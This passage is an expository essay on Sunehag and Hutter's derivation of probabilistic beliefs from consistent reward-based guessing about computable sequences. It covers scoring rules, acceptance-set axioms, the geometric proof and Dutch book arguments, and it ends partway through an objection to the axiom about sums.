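# Why an agent that makes consistent guesses about computable sequences needs probabilistic beliefs

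## What is claimed, and what is needed to follow it?

Sequence prediction means working out how a string of symbols continues, given its beginning. Many other problems reduce to it. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, point out that one can classify a new object by writing down each known object followed by its class, adding the new object at the end, and predicting the next symbol. Forecasting the weather or share prices is directly a prediction problem. A general theory of sequence prediction would therefore be a large part of a general theory of learning from experience.

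Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff worked out in the 1960s, is one candidate for a theory of prediction. Its predictor keeps every computer program whose output agrees with the data so far, gives more weight to shorter programs, and uses the weights to predict what comes next. The weights work as probabilities. In *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011), Peter Sunehag and Marcus Hutter, computer scientists at the Australian National University, proposed an answer to why a predictor should have probabilities at all. They write that to make rational guesses about which computable sequence we will see, "we need to have ...".

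The argument starts from conditions on what the agent does, not on what it believes. The most important conditions concern how its guesses change when the rewards for right and wrong guesses change. The proof shows that an agent that meets the conditions chooses as though it had assigned a probability to each possible sequence and sought the highest average reward.

### The guessing game

A hidden program runs on a known machine and prints bits, which the agent sees one at a time. To guess, the agent must name a program whose output agrees with the bits so far. The rest of that program's output is the agent's prediction. The programs are numbered T1, T2, T3 and so on. If the agent names Ti and the hidden program is Tj, the agent receives the reward R(i,j), which can be negative. The agent can also decline to guess and receive zero.

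Suppose that only three programs are in play:

- T1 prints 000000…
- T2 prints 010101…
- T3 prints 011011…

The first bit is 0, which all three programs print, so the agent learns nothing from it. The second bit is 1, which rules out T1. The third bit will separate T2 from T3, but if the agent has to guess before it arrives, the data don't determine which of the two to choose.

If the hidden program can be any program, the agent never escapes this difficulty. After 0101, the program may alternate forever, or it may alternate for a thousand bits, or a thousand and two, and then print only zeros. However many bits the agent has seen, infinitely many programs print exactly those bits and then differ later. The agent needs something besides the data to choose among them, and the claim is about what form that must take.

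In the game, the agent names a single program, though Sunehag and Hutter note that it may weigh up many before choosing. The hidden process involves no randomness, since it is a single program with a single output. Sunehag and Hutter argue that this is only a minor restriction, because Solomonoff's weights over deterministic programs give the same predictions as suitable weights over a much larger class that includes random processes.

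### Programs, and why they fit in one list

The exact notion of a program comes from Turing (1936), in *On computable numbers, with an application to the Entscheidungsproblem*. His machine has a finite number of internal states and scans a tape one square at a time. The current state and the scanned symbol determine what the machine prints or erases, whether it moves one square left or right, and which state it enters next. A program is the finite list of rules that specify these steps. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* shows that two rules are enough for the alternating sequence. In state 1 the machine prints 0, moves right and enters state 2; in state 2 it prints 1, moves right and returns to state 1.

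A computable sequence is a sequence of symbols that some program outputs. The binary digits of pi are an example, although they look patternless. Most computer scientists accept the Church–Turing thesis, that a Turing machine can compute anything a definite procedure can. If they are right, the computable sequences are the ones that follow some mechanical rule.

All programs fit in one numbered list because each program is a finite text. Turing wrote each machine's rules in a standard form that uses seven symbols, then replaced the symbols with the digits 1 to 7. His machine for 010101… becomes a 47-digit number that begins 3133253117. Sorting the programs by number gives the list T1, T2, T3, … The three programs of the small example would be much further down this list. No two sequences share a number, but each sequence has many numbers, because adding a rule that is never used changes a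 program's number but not its output.

Because the programs can be listed, an agent can hold one weight for each program and add the weights term by term. This would not work for the set of all infinite bit strings, which is too large to list.

Some programs stop producing digits, and Turing proved that no general procedure can determine from a program's number whether it will print for ever. (It follows that the sequence whose nth digit is 1 if program number n prints for ever, and 0 otherwise, is not computable.) For a prediction of the next h bits, Sunehag and Hutter restrict the game to programs that output at least h bits. The restricted list is well defined mathematically, but an agent could not in general produce it by checking each program and removing the ones that stall.

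A universal machine, another of Turing's ideas, is a single machine that can imitate all the others. Given a description of any machine, it prints what that machine would print. Sunehag and Hutter fix one universal machine as the reference machine, and both the hidden program and the agent's guess are programs for it. The choice of reference machine affects how long each program is, and so which probabilities Solomonoff's method recommends, but it doesn't affect the claim that the agent needs probabilities.

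### Degrees of belief and expected reward

Rathmanner and Hutter set out three traditional readings of probability. Only the subjectivist reading fits a probability over hidden programs. A frequentist takes the probability of an event to be the share of trials in which it happens, as the number of trials grows without end. The hidden program runs once, so there is no series of trials to count. An objectivist takes probabilities to be real properties of a world with chance in it, but the hidden program was already fixed before the first bit appeared. A subjectivist takes a probability to be a degree of belief, which is how strongly the agent expects an outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1.

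Two agents can hold different degrees of belief without either having made a mistake. Rathmanner and Hutter imagine two men who draw balls from the same urn, putting each ball back. Fred draws 50 white and 20 black, and Scott draws 30 white and 40 black. Fred will estimate the ratio of white to black at about 5 to 2 and Scott at about 3 to 4, and both estimates are justified by what each man saw. Rathmanner and Hutter also mention a bookmaker who offers odds of 3 to 1 on a horse. The odds correspond to a probability of 0.25, which need not mean that the horse has won a quarter of its races.

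Expected reward connects degrees of belief with choices. For each outcome, multiply the reward by the probability of the outcome, and add up the results. Let the agent in the three-program game start, before it has seen any bits, with probabilities 0.6 for T1, 0.3 for T2 and 0.1 for T3. A guess of T1 earns 1 if it is right and costs 1 if it is wrong. A guess of T2 earns 4 if it is right and costs 1 if it is wrong. Then:

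- naming T1 has expected reward 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.2
- naming T2 has expected reward 0.6 × (−1) + 0.3 × 4 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.5

The agent names T2, even though it thinks T1 is twice as likely. If the prize for T2 drops from 4 to 2, the expected reward of naming T2 falls to −0.1, and the agent goes back to T1 although its beliefs haven't changed.

The claim concerns the same calculation run backwards. Suppose an observer can see the agent's choices but not its probabilities. The observer offers the agent a guess of T2 that wins a prize if it is right and loses 1 if it is wrong, and slowly raises the prize from zero. The agent refuses until the prize reaches 7/3, because a 0.3 chance of winning 7/3 offsets a 0.7 chance of losing 1. The observer can then recover the agent's belief as 1/(1 + 7/3) = 0.3, using the same formula that turns the bookmaker's 3 to 1 into 0.25.

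We can do this arithmetic on the switching points of any agent, consistent or not. The numbers for T1, T2 and T3 need not add up to one, or predict the agent's verdicts on more complicated offers. Sunehag and Hutter prove that they do both if the agent is consistent.

### What goes in and what comes out

The rewards are given at the start, on a utility scale. This means that a reward of 2 is exactly twice as good for the agent as a reward of 1, and that the numbers already include any dislike of risk. Sums of money often don't work this way, since a second million is worth less to most people than the first.

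In *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning*, a companion paper that treats the subject at more length, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) compare their starting point with those of two classic results. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived utilities from preferences and probabilities. Leonard Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from preferences alone. Sunehag and Hutter derive probabilities from preferences and utilities. They have less to derive than Savage did, and their approach suits reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from numerical rewards that come with the task. But a critic who doubts that rewards come on a numerical scale can reject the premise that utilities are given.

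The second assumption is that the agent has a verdict on every possible contract, where a contract is a list of rewards, one for each outcome, which the agent accepts or rejects. The companion paper states that much depends on this assumption. Someone who only has to choose between two pizza companies with equal prices and equally good pizza can manage with the belief that one is more likely to deliver on time, without putting a number on it. The same agent needs numbers once it has to answer consistently for all contracts at once.

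The result is a set of probabilistic beliefs, which are non-negative weights on the outcomes, summing to one, such that the agent's choices maximise expected reward. Sunehag and Hutter call these beliefs implicit. The decision maker could be a person, an animal, a machine or a list of rules, and its actual way of deciding might not involve probability at all. The claim that the agent needs "to have" beliefs is therefore stronger than the theorem, which shows that probabilities can explain the agent's decisions but not that the agent stores them anywhere.

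### Four principles, and the meaning of "rational"

In *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* the claim is one step in a longer derivation, which is meant to lead to the whole of Solomonoff induction and on to AIXI, Hutter's extension of it to agents whose actions affect what they observe. The derivation rests on four principles:

1. Computability: the agent must answer with a program. This settles what the alternatives are.
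2. Rationality: the agent's choice must depend on the rewards in a consistent way. This yields probabilistic beliefs over the alternatives.
3. Indifference: the first choice between programs may depend only on their lengths and on the rewards. This fixes the prior, meaning the agent's probabilities before it has seen any of the sequence.
4. Time consistency: a new bit that agrees with the chosen program does not change the choice, so long as the rewards stay the same and concern the same bits. This yields conditioning, in which the agent drops the programs that the new bit rules out and rescales the rest.

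All four principles constrain outward behaviour, which is why Sunehag and Hutter chose them. They also explain why each is needed. Computability is part of the task itself. Without the rationality principle, an agent could name the same very short program whatever the rewards were. Without indifference, it could start from any beliefs, and without time consistency, it could later change its mind about what its starting beliefs had been. The claim about probabilistic beliefs needs only the first two principles, so rejecting Solomonoff's preference for short programs does not refute it.

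Sunehag and Hutter use "rational" to mean internally consistent, following von Neumann and Morgenstern and Savage. An agent is inconsistent if it names T1 under one set of rewards but decides that T2 is strictly better when every reward is doubled. A rational agent can still be wrong. An agent that starts with probability 0.98 on T3 for no reason, and loses heavily whenever the hidden program is T1, counts as fully rational provided that all its verdicts fit that 0.98.

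A stricter definition could not have guaranteed success either, at least when actions have consequences. Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, recall an example of Hutter's in which one of two actions brings the highest reward forever and the other the lowest, and the agent cannot find out beforehand which is which.

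## What must a reward structure look like to turn beliefs into guesses?

A reward structure is a table of rewards R(i,j), with a row for each program i the agent could name and a column for each program j that could be printing the sequence. Changing the size of a reward can change the best guess, as it did for T2, and so can changing which guesses earn a reward.

In the small example, all three programs are still possible after the first bit, and their next bits are 0, 1 and 1. Suppose the agent now gives T1, T2 and T3 the probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. One reward table gives 1 for naming the right program and 0 for naming a wrong one. Another gives 1 if the named program has the right next bit and −1 if it doesn't.

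| Guess | Right program: reward if T1, T2, T3 is true | Expected reward | Right next bit: reward if T1, T2, T3 is true | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.4 | 1, −1, −1 | −0.2 |
| T2 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.3 | −1, 1, 1 | 0.2 |
| T3 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.3 | −1, 1, 1 | 0.2 |

With the first table, the agent should name T1. With the second, it should name T2 or T3, and so predict a 1, even though it thinks T1 is more likely than either. The probabilities come from Tom Mitchell's textbook chapter *Bayesian Learning*, where the first of three hypotheses classifies a new case as positive and the other two classify it as negative.

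### Identifying a program and predicting its output

Sunehag and Hutter allow both kinds of table and treat them as different tasks. If the reward depends on exactly which program the agent names, the task is to identify the hypothesis that explains the data. They relate this task to minimum description length, a method that picks the hypothesis with the smallest total length for the hypothesis and the data encoded with its help. Mitchell shows that the method picks the most probable hypothesis if a hypothesis of probability p has a code of length −log₂ p. In the guessing game, a program that fits the data reproduces them exactly, so the data need no extra space and the method picks the shortest program that fits.

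If the reward depends only on the bits, the task is prediction. With the next-bit table, the agent adds up the probabilities of all programs whose next bit is 1, does the same for 0, and predicts the bit with the larger total (here, 0.6 against 0.4). This weighted majority vote also minimises the expected number of errors, because the expected reward of a prediction is 1 minus twice the probability that it is wrong.

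Under a next-bit table, naming a program amounts to guessing the next bit. T2 and T3 have identical rows, and so does every other program that starts with 0 and continues with 1, including programs that the agent considers almost impossible. An observer who sees the agent name T2 can tell that it expects a 1, but not whether it thinks T2 is more likely than T3.

For longer predictions, the best guess also depends on the table's reward for partly right answers. The next two bits are 00 for T1, 10 for T2 and 11 for T3. If the agent earns 1 only when both bits are right, its best guess is T1, with an expected reward of 0.4. If it earns 1 for each right bit, the expected reward is 1.1 for T1, 1.3 for T2 and 0.9 for T3, so the agent should name T2.

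Voting bit by bit can produce a string that none of the candidate programs prints. If three equally likely programs continue with 011, 101 and 110, the majority at each position is 1, so the vote gives 111. Mitchell notes this as a curious property of weighted voting. It causes no trouble in Sunehag and Hutter's game, because every finite string has a program that prints it, and the agent can name that program.

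### From accepting a contract to choosing a guess

Each row of the table is a contract, since it lists what the agent receives in each outcome if it names that row's program. Declining to guess is a contract that gives zero reward in every outcome. Sunehag and Hutter therefore first ask whether the agent would accept a given row at all, which is a simpler question than which row it would choose.

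Even the best guess can be worse than declining to guess. If the first table instead gives a reward of −1 for naming a wrong program, T1 has an expected reward of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, while T2 and T3 each have −0.4. T1 is still the best guess, but the agent does better by declining.

Sunehag and Hutter define preferring contract x to contract y as accepting the contract x − y, so the agent compares two rows of a table by subtracting one from the other. In the next-bit table, switching from T1 to T2 changes the reward by −2, 2 and 2 in the three outcomes. The expected change is 0.4, so the agent accepts the switch. In the table that rewards the right program, the same switch changes the reward by −1, 1 and 0. The expected change is −0.1, so the agent refuses. Given several rows, the agent picks one that it would accept in exchange for any of the others. These preferences are transitive because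 accepted contracts are closed under sums. If the agent accepts x − y and y − z, it must also accept their sum, x − z.

The difference between two rows is usually not itself a row of the table, so the reduction works only if the agent also judges contracts it has not been offered.

The definition also rules out some cautious ways of choosing, such as judging every contract by its worst outcome. With two possible outcomes, an agent that chooses this way refuses the contract (4, −1), because it could lose 1. But it chooses (4, 4) over (0, 5), because the worst outcome is 4 rather than 0, even though (4, 4) minus (0, 5) is (4, −1), the contract it refused. Sunehag and Hutter instead assume that only the difference between two options matters, whatever the agent would have received anyway. This assumption already goes much of the way to expected reward, and they make it part of a definition without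 arguing for it separately.

### One table and many tables

When the table rewards naming the right program, an agent with beliefs 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 names T1, and so does an agent with beliefs 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. The guess shows only that the agent considers neither of the other programs more probable than T1.

We can picture every possible set of beliefs over three programs as a point in a triangle, with certainty about one program at each corner. A reward table divides the triangle into regions, one for each guess, and a guess reveals only which region the beliefs are in. *Power Diagram Detection with Applications to Information Elicitation* (2017) contains the same picture for a weather forecast, with sun, rain and snow at the corners. The borders are always straight because the two guesses on either side have equal expected reward there, which is a linear equation in the probabilities.

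Rewards can elicit truthful answers to only some questions, because the regions of beliefs where each answer is best must have straight borders. For a finite set of answers, *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) proves that suitable rewards exist only if these regions form a power diagram, which is a division of space into straight-edged cells around weighted points. Suppose someone wants to know whether an agent is more than half sure of any one of three programs. "Yes" should have a higher expected reward than "no" for agents with beliefs of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, or of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. The average of these three sets of beliefs gives each program 1/3. Because expected reward is linear in the agent's beliefs, "yes" must also have the higher expected reward for an agent with these average beliefs, even though its truthful answer is "no". So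 no choice of rewards makes the truthful answer best for all four agents.

An observer learns far more by varying the stakes, as with the rising prize for T2. Suppose a contract gives a reward of a if the hidden program is Ti and a penalty of b otherwise. Its expected reward is pa − (1 − p)b, where p is the agent's probability for Ti, so the agent accepts when p exceeds b/(a + b). To test whether p exceeds a threshold t, the observer sets a to 1 − t and b to t.

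If p = 0.4 for T1, the agent refuses at t = 0.5, accepts at 0.25 and 0.375, and refuses at 0.4375. These four responses place p between 0.375 and 0.4375, and ten offers of this kind would place it within a thousandth. A single guess fits many beliefs, which is why the rationality principle concerns how guesses change with the rewards.

### When the guess is a number

The observer can combine all these offers in one table by letting the agent state a probability. Let x be 1 if the next bit is 1, and 0 otherwise. Let p be the agent's real probability that x = 1, and let q be the number it states. The table has a row for every q from 0 to 1 and a column for each of the two values of x.

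A reward of this kind is a scoring rule. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if no statement has a higher expected reward than the honest one, and strictly proper if every dishonest statement has a lower expected reward. The two best-known examples are the quadratic and logarithmic rules, which *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) traces to Brier in 1950 and Good in 1952, respectively.

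The quadratic reward is −(q − x)². Its expected value is

−p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = −(q − p)² − p(1 − p).

The last term doesn't contain q, so the agent can't influence it. The term −(q − p)² is zero when q = p and negative otherwise. The agent therefore maximizes its expected reward only by honestly stating p, and stating any other q lowers that reward by (q − p)².

The logarithmic reward is ln q if x = 1 and ln(1 − q) if x = 0. Its expected value is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q), and for q strictly between 0 and 1 the derivative with respect to q is

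p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q) = (p − q)/(q(1 − q)).

The derivative is positive when q is below p and negative when q is above p, so the expected reward rises until q reaches p and then falls. If p is 0 or 1, the expected reward rises as q moves all the way to p. This reward is therefore also strictly proper.

The reward −|q − x| looks just as natural, but it is not proper. Its expected value is

−p(1 − q) − (1 − p)q = −p + (2p − 1)q,

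which is a straight line in q. If p is above 1/2 the line rises, and the agent should state 1. If p is below 1/2 it should state 0. Honesty costs the agent nothing only if p is 0, 1 or exactly 1/2, and at 1/2 every other statement does equally well. The table shows the expected rewards when p = 0.6, as it is for the next bit in the example.

| Stated q | −(q − x)² | Logarithmic | −\|q − x\| |
|---|---|---|---|
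| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.693 | −0.50 |
| 0.6 | −0.24 | −0.673 | −0.48 |
| 0.9 | −0.33 | −0.984 | −0.42 |
| 1 | −0.40 | −∞ | −0.40 |

*Linear Functions to the Extended Reals* (2021) lists paying a forecaster the probability she gave to whatever then happened as an example of a rule that is not proper, though it seems fair. For a single bit, this payment equals 1 − |q − x|, so it has the same fault as penalizing her by the absolute error |q − x|.

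Under the reward −|q − x|, an agent that really believes 0.6 states 1, so the observer learns only which bit the agent thinks is more likely. *Properization* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2018) works out this case and gives a general remedy. For a reward table R(i,j), the agent states its beliefs, a clerk looks up the best guess under those beliefs, and the agent receives what that guess earns. Lying may lead the clerk to a guess that is worse by the agent's real beliefs, but never to a better one. The resulting reward is proper whenever a best guess exists, but it may not be strictly proper. With the next-bit table, for example, every q above 1/2 leads the clerk to the same guess and earns the same reward.

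A strictly proper reward avoids this because it contains bets at every level. Gneiting and Raftery present the statistician Mark Schervish's theorem that, under mild conditions, a proper reward for a yes-or-no event is a weighted mixture of bets at different thresholds. For the quadratic reward, the bets are contracts, one for each t between 0 and 1, that pay 1 − t if x = 1 and cost t if x = 0. Stating q counts as accepting exactly the contracts with t below q. With equal weights, these add up to q − q²/2 if x = 1 and −q²/2 if x = 0, which is half the quadratic reward plus a bonus of 1/2 when x = 1 that doesn't depend on q. If the agent overstates its probability, it accepts some bad bets, and if it understates it, it misses some good ones.

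The logarithmic reward contains the same bets but weights the bet at threshold t by 1/(t(1 − t)), which grows without limit as t approaches 0 or 1. An agent that states a probability of 1 and is wrong therefore suffers an infinite loss.

None of this proves that an agent has a probability to state. The cautious agent that looks only at the worst outcome would state 1/2 under the quadratic reward, whatever the evidence, because any other number risks a larger loss. Propriety guarantees honest statements from an agent that maximises expected reward, which is the behaviour Sunehag and Hutter are trying to derive from simpler conditions.

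### Rewards that shrink along the list

When the hidden program can be any program, each row of the table has infinitely many entries. Sunehag and Hutter then require R(i,j) to tend to 0 in every row as j grows. They interpret this as treating Tj as increasingly hard to guess as j becomes very large. Later in the paper, where the agent's actions affect its environment, they describe the same condition as lower stakes in environments far down the list, and concede that it is somewhat restrictive. The condition ensures that the beliefs are an ordinary list of weights with a finite sum, which a wider choice of contracts would not guarantee.

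The table that gives 1 for the right program and 0 for a wrong one meets the condition, because each row contains a single 1 and otherwise only zeros. A small change, such as giving −1 for a wrong program, violates the condition because the entries of every row then settle at −1. The contract that pays a and costs b, which was useful for finding out the agent's beliefs, also violates it, because its entries settle at −b.

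Sunehag and Hutter's reward for predicting the next bit also violates the condition. Whatever the agent has seen so far, infinitely many programs continue the sequence with 0 and infinitely many with 1. Each row therefore contains both +1 and −1 infinitely often, so it does not converge. Their theorem for shrinking rewards does not cover the table they then use for prediction.

Scaling the rewards down until they meet the condition would change the predictions. If we divide the next-bit reward by j whenever the hidden program is Tj, then with beliefs 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the three votes become 0.4, 0.15 and 0.1, and the agent predicts 0 instead of 1. Brehmer and Gneiting describe the same distortion for forecasts of a quantity on the real line. When a proper reward is multiplied by a weight that varies with the outcome, the forecaster no longer does best by stating her beliefs. Under the logarithmic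 reward, she does best by stating her beliefs multiplied by the weights and rescaled. In the example, the agent would state about 0.62, 0.23 and 0.15.

### Strings of bits as the outcomes

A better fix is to treat the value of the next bit as the outcome, because programs differ in a way that matters for predicting that bit only if one continues with 0 and the other with 1. There are then two outcomes, however many programs there are. A contract is a pair of rewards, one for each outcome, and predicting a 1 is the contract with a reward of −1 if the bit is 0 and +1 if the bit is 1.

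The next h bits have 2^h possible outcomes, one for each string. With h = 3 the reward table has 8 rows and 8 columns, and with h = 10 it has 1,024 of each, or just over a million entries. Because each row is finite, the agent can face any rewards at all, including the next-bit reward. Sunehag and Hutter use this set-up when they turn to updating, where the decision rule takes any 2^h-by-2^h table and returns a string of h bits.

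The probability of a string is the total probability of the programs that print it. In the example, 0 has probability 0.4 and 1 has probability 0.6. These probabilities don't determine the probability of each program, since the 0.6 might be 0.3 for each of T2 and T3, or 0.6 for one and 0 for the other. Contracts on the next two bits would distinguish T2 from T3, but for every h there are programs that agree on the next h bits and differ later. The repaired argument therefore supports beliefs about the next h bits, for any h, but not beliefs about which program is running.

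Beliefs for different values of h must also be consistent with each other. Sunehag and Hutter illustrate this with two horse races. Someone who can decide on every bet about both races can also decide on bets about the first race alone, since these are bets whose rewards don't depend on the second. The probability that a horse wins the first race is then the sum, over all results of the second, of the probability that the horse wins and that result occurs. In the same way, an agent that can decide on all two-bit contracts can also decide on one-bit contracts, and its probability for 1 must equal its probability for 10 plus its probability for 11, here 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6.

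Two programs with the same next h bits fall into the same outcome, so this kind of table can't reward the agent for naming the right one. The repair therefore works only for prediction, and identifying the hidden program among all programs still requires the infinite list.

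## Why does consistency force probabilities when the possible sequences are few?

When there are only m possible outcomes, we can write a contract as x = (x₁, …, x_m), where x_j is the reward for outcome j. Each contract is then a point in m-dimensional space, and the acceptance set Z, which holds all the contracts the agent is willing to accept, is a region of that space. If the agent has probabilistic beliefs, Z contains every contract with positive expected reward and none with negative expected reward. Sunehag and Hutter prove that any Z satisfying four conditions must have this form.

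### The four axioms

The agent may find a contract acceptable, rejectable or both, where "both" means that it is indifferent. In their companion paper, Sunehag and Hutter call the agent rational if it meets these conditions:

1. Completeness: every contract x is acceptable, rejectable or both.
2. Symmetry: x is acceptable if and only if −x is rejectable.
3. Closure: if x and y are in Z, and λ and γ are non-negative numbers, then λx + γy is in Z.
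4. Sure gains: if x_k ≥ 0 for every k, then x is in Z. If x_k < 0 for every k, then x is not in Z.

Under symmetry, an agent can reject a contract x only if it would accept −x, the other side of the bet. An agent that rejects a bet on T1 must therefore be willing to bet against T1 on the same terms, which is a much stronger commitment than declining to guess and receiving zero. Together, completeness and symmetry require the agent to accept at least one of x and −x for every contract x. Sunehag and Hutter's shorter paper, *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, lists only three axioms because its decision function gives a decision for every contract, so completeness is built in.

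### The proof in the plane

When there are two outcomes, we can plot the contracts with x₁ on the horizontal axis and x₂ on the vertical axis.

The sure-gains axiom puts the whole upper right quadrant into Z, including its edges, and keeps the inside of the lower left quadrant out.

Closure makes Z a convex cone. If Z contains a point, it contains the whole ray from the origin through that point, and if it contains two points, it contains everything in the wedge between their rays. The set −Z, the reflection of Z through the origin, is also a convex cone.

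By completeness and symmetry, Z and −Z together cover the plane, so the wedge Z must be at least 180 degrees wide.

Z can't be wider than that. If it were, some point x and its opposite −x would both lie strictly inside Z, each with a small disc of accepted contracts around it. Averaging the two discs would give a disc of accepted contracts around the origin. Since Z also contains every multiple of these contracts, it would fill the plane and include sure losses such as (−1, −1), which the sure-gains axiom forbids.

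So Z is half of the plane, and its border is a straight line through the origin. The line can't cut through the upper right quadrant, so it slopes down to the right or runs along an axis. This means that an arrow pointing into Z at right angles to the line has no negative component. If we rescale the arrow so that its components p₁ and p₂ sum to one, they are the agent's probabilities. A contract lies on the arrow's side of the line exactly when its expected reward, p₁x₁ + p₂x₂, is positive. For an agent with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, the line runs through (7, −3) and (−7, 3).

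With more outcomes, a flat surface takes the place of the line. Sunehag and Hutter obtain it from the Hahn–Banach theorem, a standard result that guarantees a flat boundary between two convex sets whose interiors don't overlap. Their theorem says that there are numbers p_i ≥ 0 with

{x : Σ p_i x_i > 0} ⊂ Z ⊆ {x : Σ p_i x_i ≥ 0}.

The weights are unique once they sum to one, because for any two different lists of weights, some contract would have a positive expected reward under one list and a negative one under the other. No weight can be negative. If one were, the contract that pays 1 in that outcome and 0 in every other would have a negative expected reward, and the agent would have to refuse a contract that cannot lose.

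### Finding the probabilities

The geometric proof shows that the probabilities exist, but a series of offers shows more clearly why the agent can't avoid them. For A, the first of three outcomes, the observer can offer the same contracts as in the earlier threshold test, (1 − q, −q, −q), and slowly raise q from zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the standard description, in which the agent pays a price q for a ticket worth 1 if A happens.

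At q = 0 the contract is (1, 0, 0), which cannot lose, so the agent accepts. When q is above 1, the contract loses in every outcome, so the agent refuses. Lowering q by d is the same as adding the contract (d, d, d), which the agent also accepts, so an agent that accepts at one value of q accepts at every lower value. The agent therefore switches from accepting to refusing at a single value of q between 0 and 1.

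The switching points for the three outcomes must add up to one. Suppose that they were 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. The agent would then accept tickets at the slightly lower prices of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.25:

- (0.55, −0.45, −0.45)
- (−0.35, 0.65, −0.35)
- (−0.25, −0.25, 0.75)

By closure it would have to accept their sum, (−0.05, −0.05, −0.05), which is a sure loss. If the switching points were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the agent would refuse tickets at 0.52, 0.32 and 0.12. By completeness and symmetry it would accept the other side of each, and these add up to a loss of 0.04 in every outcome. (The sure loss serves here only to contradict an axiom. Whether the threat of losing money is itself a reason to have probabilities is a separate question.)

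The three switching points also determine whether the agent accepts any other contract, except in exact ties. The agent in the first example gives T1, T2 and T3 probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. We can build a contract that guesses T2, earning 4 if right and losing 1 if wrong, from pieces that this agent already accepts.

| Piece | T1 | T2 | T3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet against T1 at price 0.65 | −0.35 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
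| Four bets on T2 at price 0.28 | −1.12 | 2.88 | −1.12 |
| Bet against T3 at price 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | −0.88 |
| Sure reward | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Total | −1 | 4 | −1 |

The agent refuses a ticket on T1 at 0.65, because that is above its switching point, so it accepts the other side. It does the same for T3 at 0.12. It also accepts tickets on T2 at 0.28 and a sure reward. Since it accepts each of these four separately, it can't consistently refuse the four combined.

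This works for any contract with positive expected reward and any finite number of outcomes. Choosing prices slightly on the safe side of the switching points leaves a sure reward a little smaller than the expected reward, here 0.35 instead of 0.5. If a contract x has negative expected reward, say −c, the agent must refuse it. The contract −x with a fee of c/2 has expected reward c/2, so the agent accepts it. Accepting x as well would then commit the agent to a sure loss of c/2.

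### Rules that break the axioms

Suppose an agent accepts any contract that wins in most of the outcomes, regardless of the sizes of the wins and losses. The agent judges every contract, treats the two sides of a bet symmetrically, doesn't change its verdict when the stakes double, and accepts sure gains. It is inconsistent only on sums. With three outcomes, for example, it accepts (1, 1, −3), (1, −3, 1) and (−3, 1, 1), which add up to (−1, −1, −1), a sure loss. No probabilities could reproduce its verdicts, because the three expected rewards add up to −1 whatever the probabilities are, so at least one of them is negative.

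The cautious agent judges a contract by its worst outcome and accepts it only if it cannot lose. Its rule satisfies the conditions on sums, multiples and sure gains, but it refuses both (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and an agent must accept at least one of them. On the drawing, its acceptance set is the upper right quadrant, a quarter of the plane instead of half. The cautious agent never loses, so its fault differs in kind from the majority rule's, and it is a fault only if an agent must have a verdict on every contract.

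The sure-gains axiom excludes an agent that accepts everything, which would satisfy the other axioms. It also excludes the rule "accept if 2x₁ − x₂ is not negative". This rule accepts (1, 1) and refuses (−1, −1), but it also refuses (0, 1), a contract that can bring a gain and never a loss. Its weights, 2 and −1, sum to one, but they are not probabilities because one is negative. Sunehag and Hutter claim that the conclusion fails if any axiom is removed, and these rules support the claim for sums, sure gains, and completeness taken together with symmetry.

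### Ties and outcomes of probability zero

The theorem doesn't determine whether the agent accepts a contract whose expected reward is exactly zero. An agent that gives two outcomes a probability of 0.5 each must accept at least one of (1, −1) and (−1, 1), but it doesn't have to accept both. It would have to accept both under a continuity axiom, which requires the agent to accept any contract that is the limit of accepted contracts. The agent accepts (1.1, −1), (1.01, −1), (1.001, −1) and so on, so it would also have to accept their limit, (1, −1). The same reasoning applies to every other contract with zero expected reward.

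Ties matter more when an outcome has probability zero. Suppose one agent looks only at the reward for outcome 1, unless that reward is exactly zero, in which case it looks at outcome 2. A second agent always ignores outcome 2. Both agents satisfy all four axioms, and both give outcome 1 probability 1 and outcome 2 probability 0. The first refuses the contract (0, −1), while the second accepts it and would also accept (0, −1,000,000). The sure-gains axiom allows the second agent's choice because it forbids accepting only those contracts that lose in every outcome, though it looks foolish to accept a contract that might lose and can't win.

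*Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory* (Armendt, 1993) mentions arguments that set a stricter standard for rational belief, treating a possible loss with no possible gain as a defect. If we strengthen the sure-gains axiom in this way, it excludes the agent that ignores outcome 2 but not the one that uses it to break ties. Adding continuity also excludes the tie-breaking agent, because that agent accepts (0.1, −1), (0.01, −1) and so on but refuses their limit, (0, −1). With both changes, every outcome must have a positive probability.

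In the guessing game, the four axioms therefore allow an agent to give a program probability zero before seeing any evidence against it. If the data later rule out all the other programs, the agent's probabilities do not determine what it should do.

### Do acceptable bets add up?

Sunehag and Hutter defend most of their axioms briefly. They argue that a multiple of a contract is just more of the same contract, and that an agent has no reason to refuse a contract it cannot lose on. For the axiom about sums, they write only that they want the sum of two acceptable contracts to be acceptable. The philosopher Frederic Schick attacked the same step in 1986 in older arguments that derive probabilities from betting.

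Armendt illustrates the objection with a man who has $2 and needs $1 for the bus, but would rather take a cab, which costs $6. He would bet $1 to win $6 if a fair die shows 6, or make the same bet on a 5. He wouldn't make both bets, because if the die showed 1 to 4, he would lose both dollars and have to walk home.

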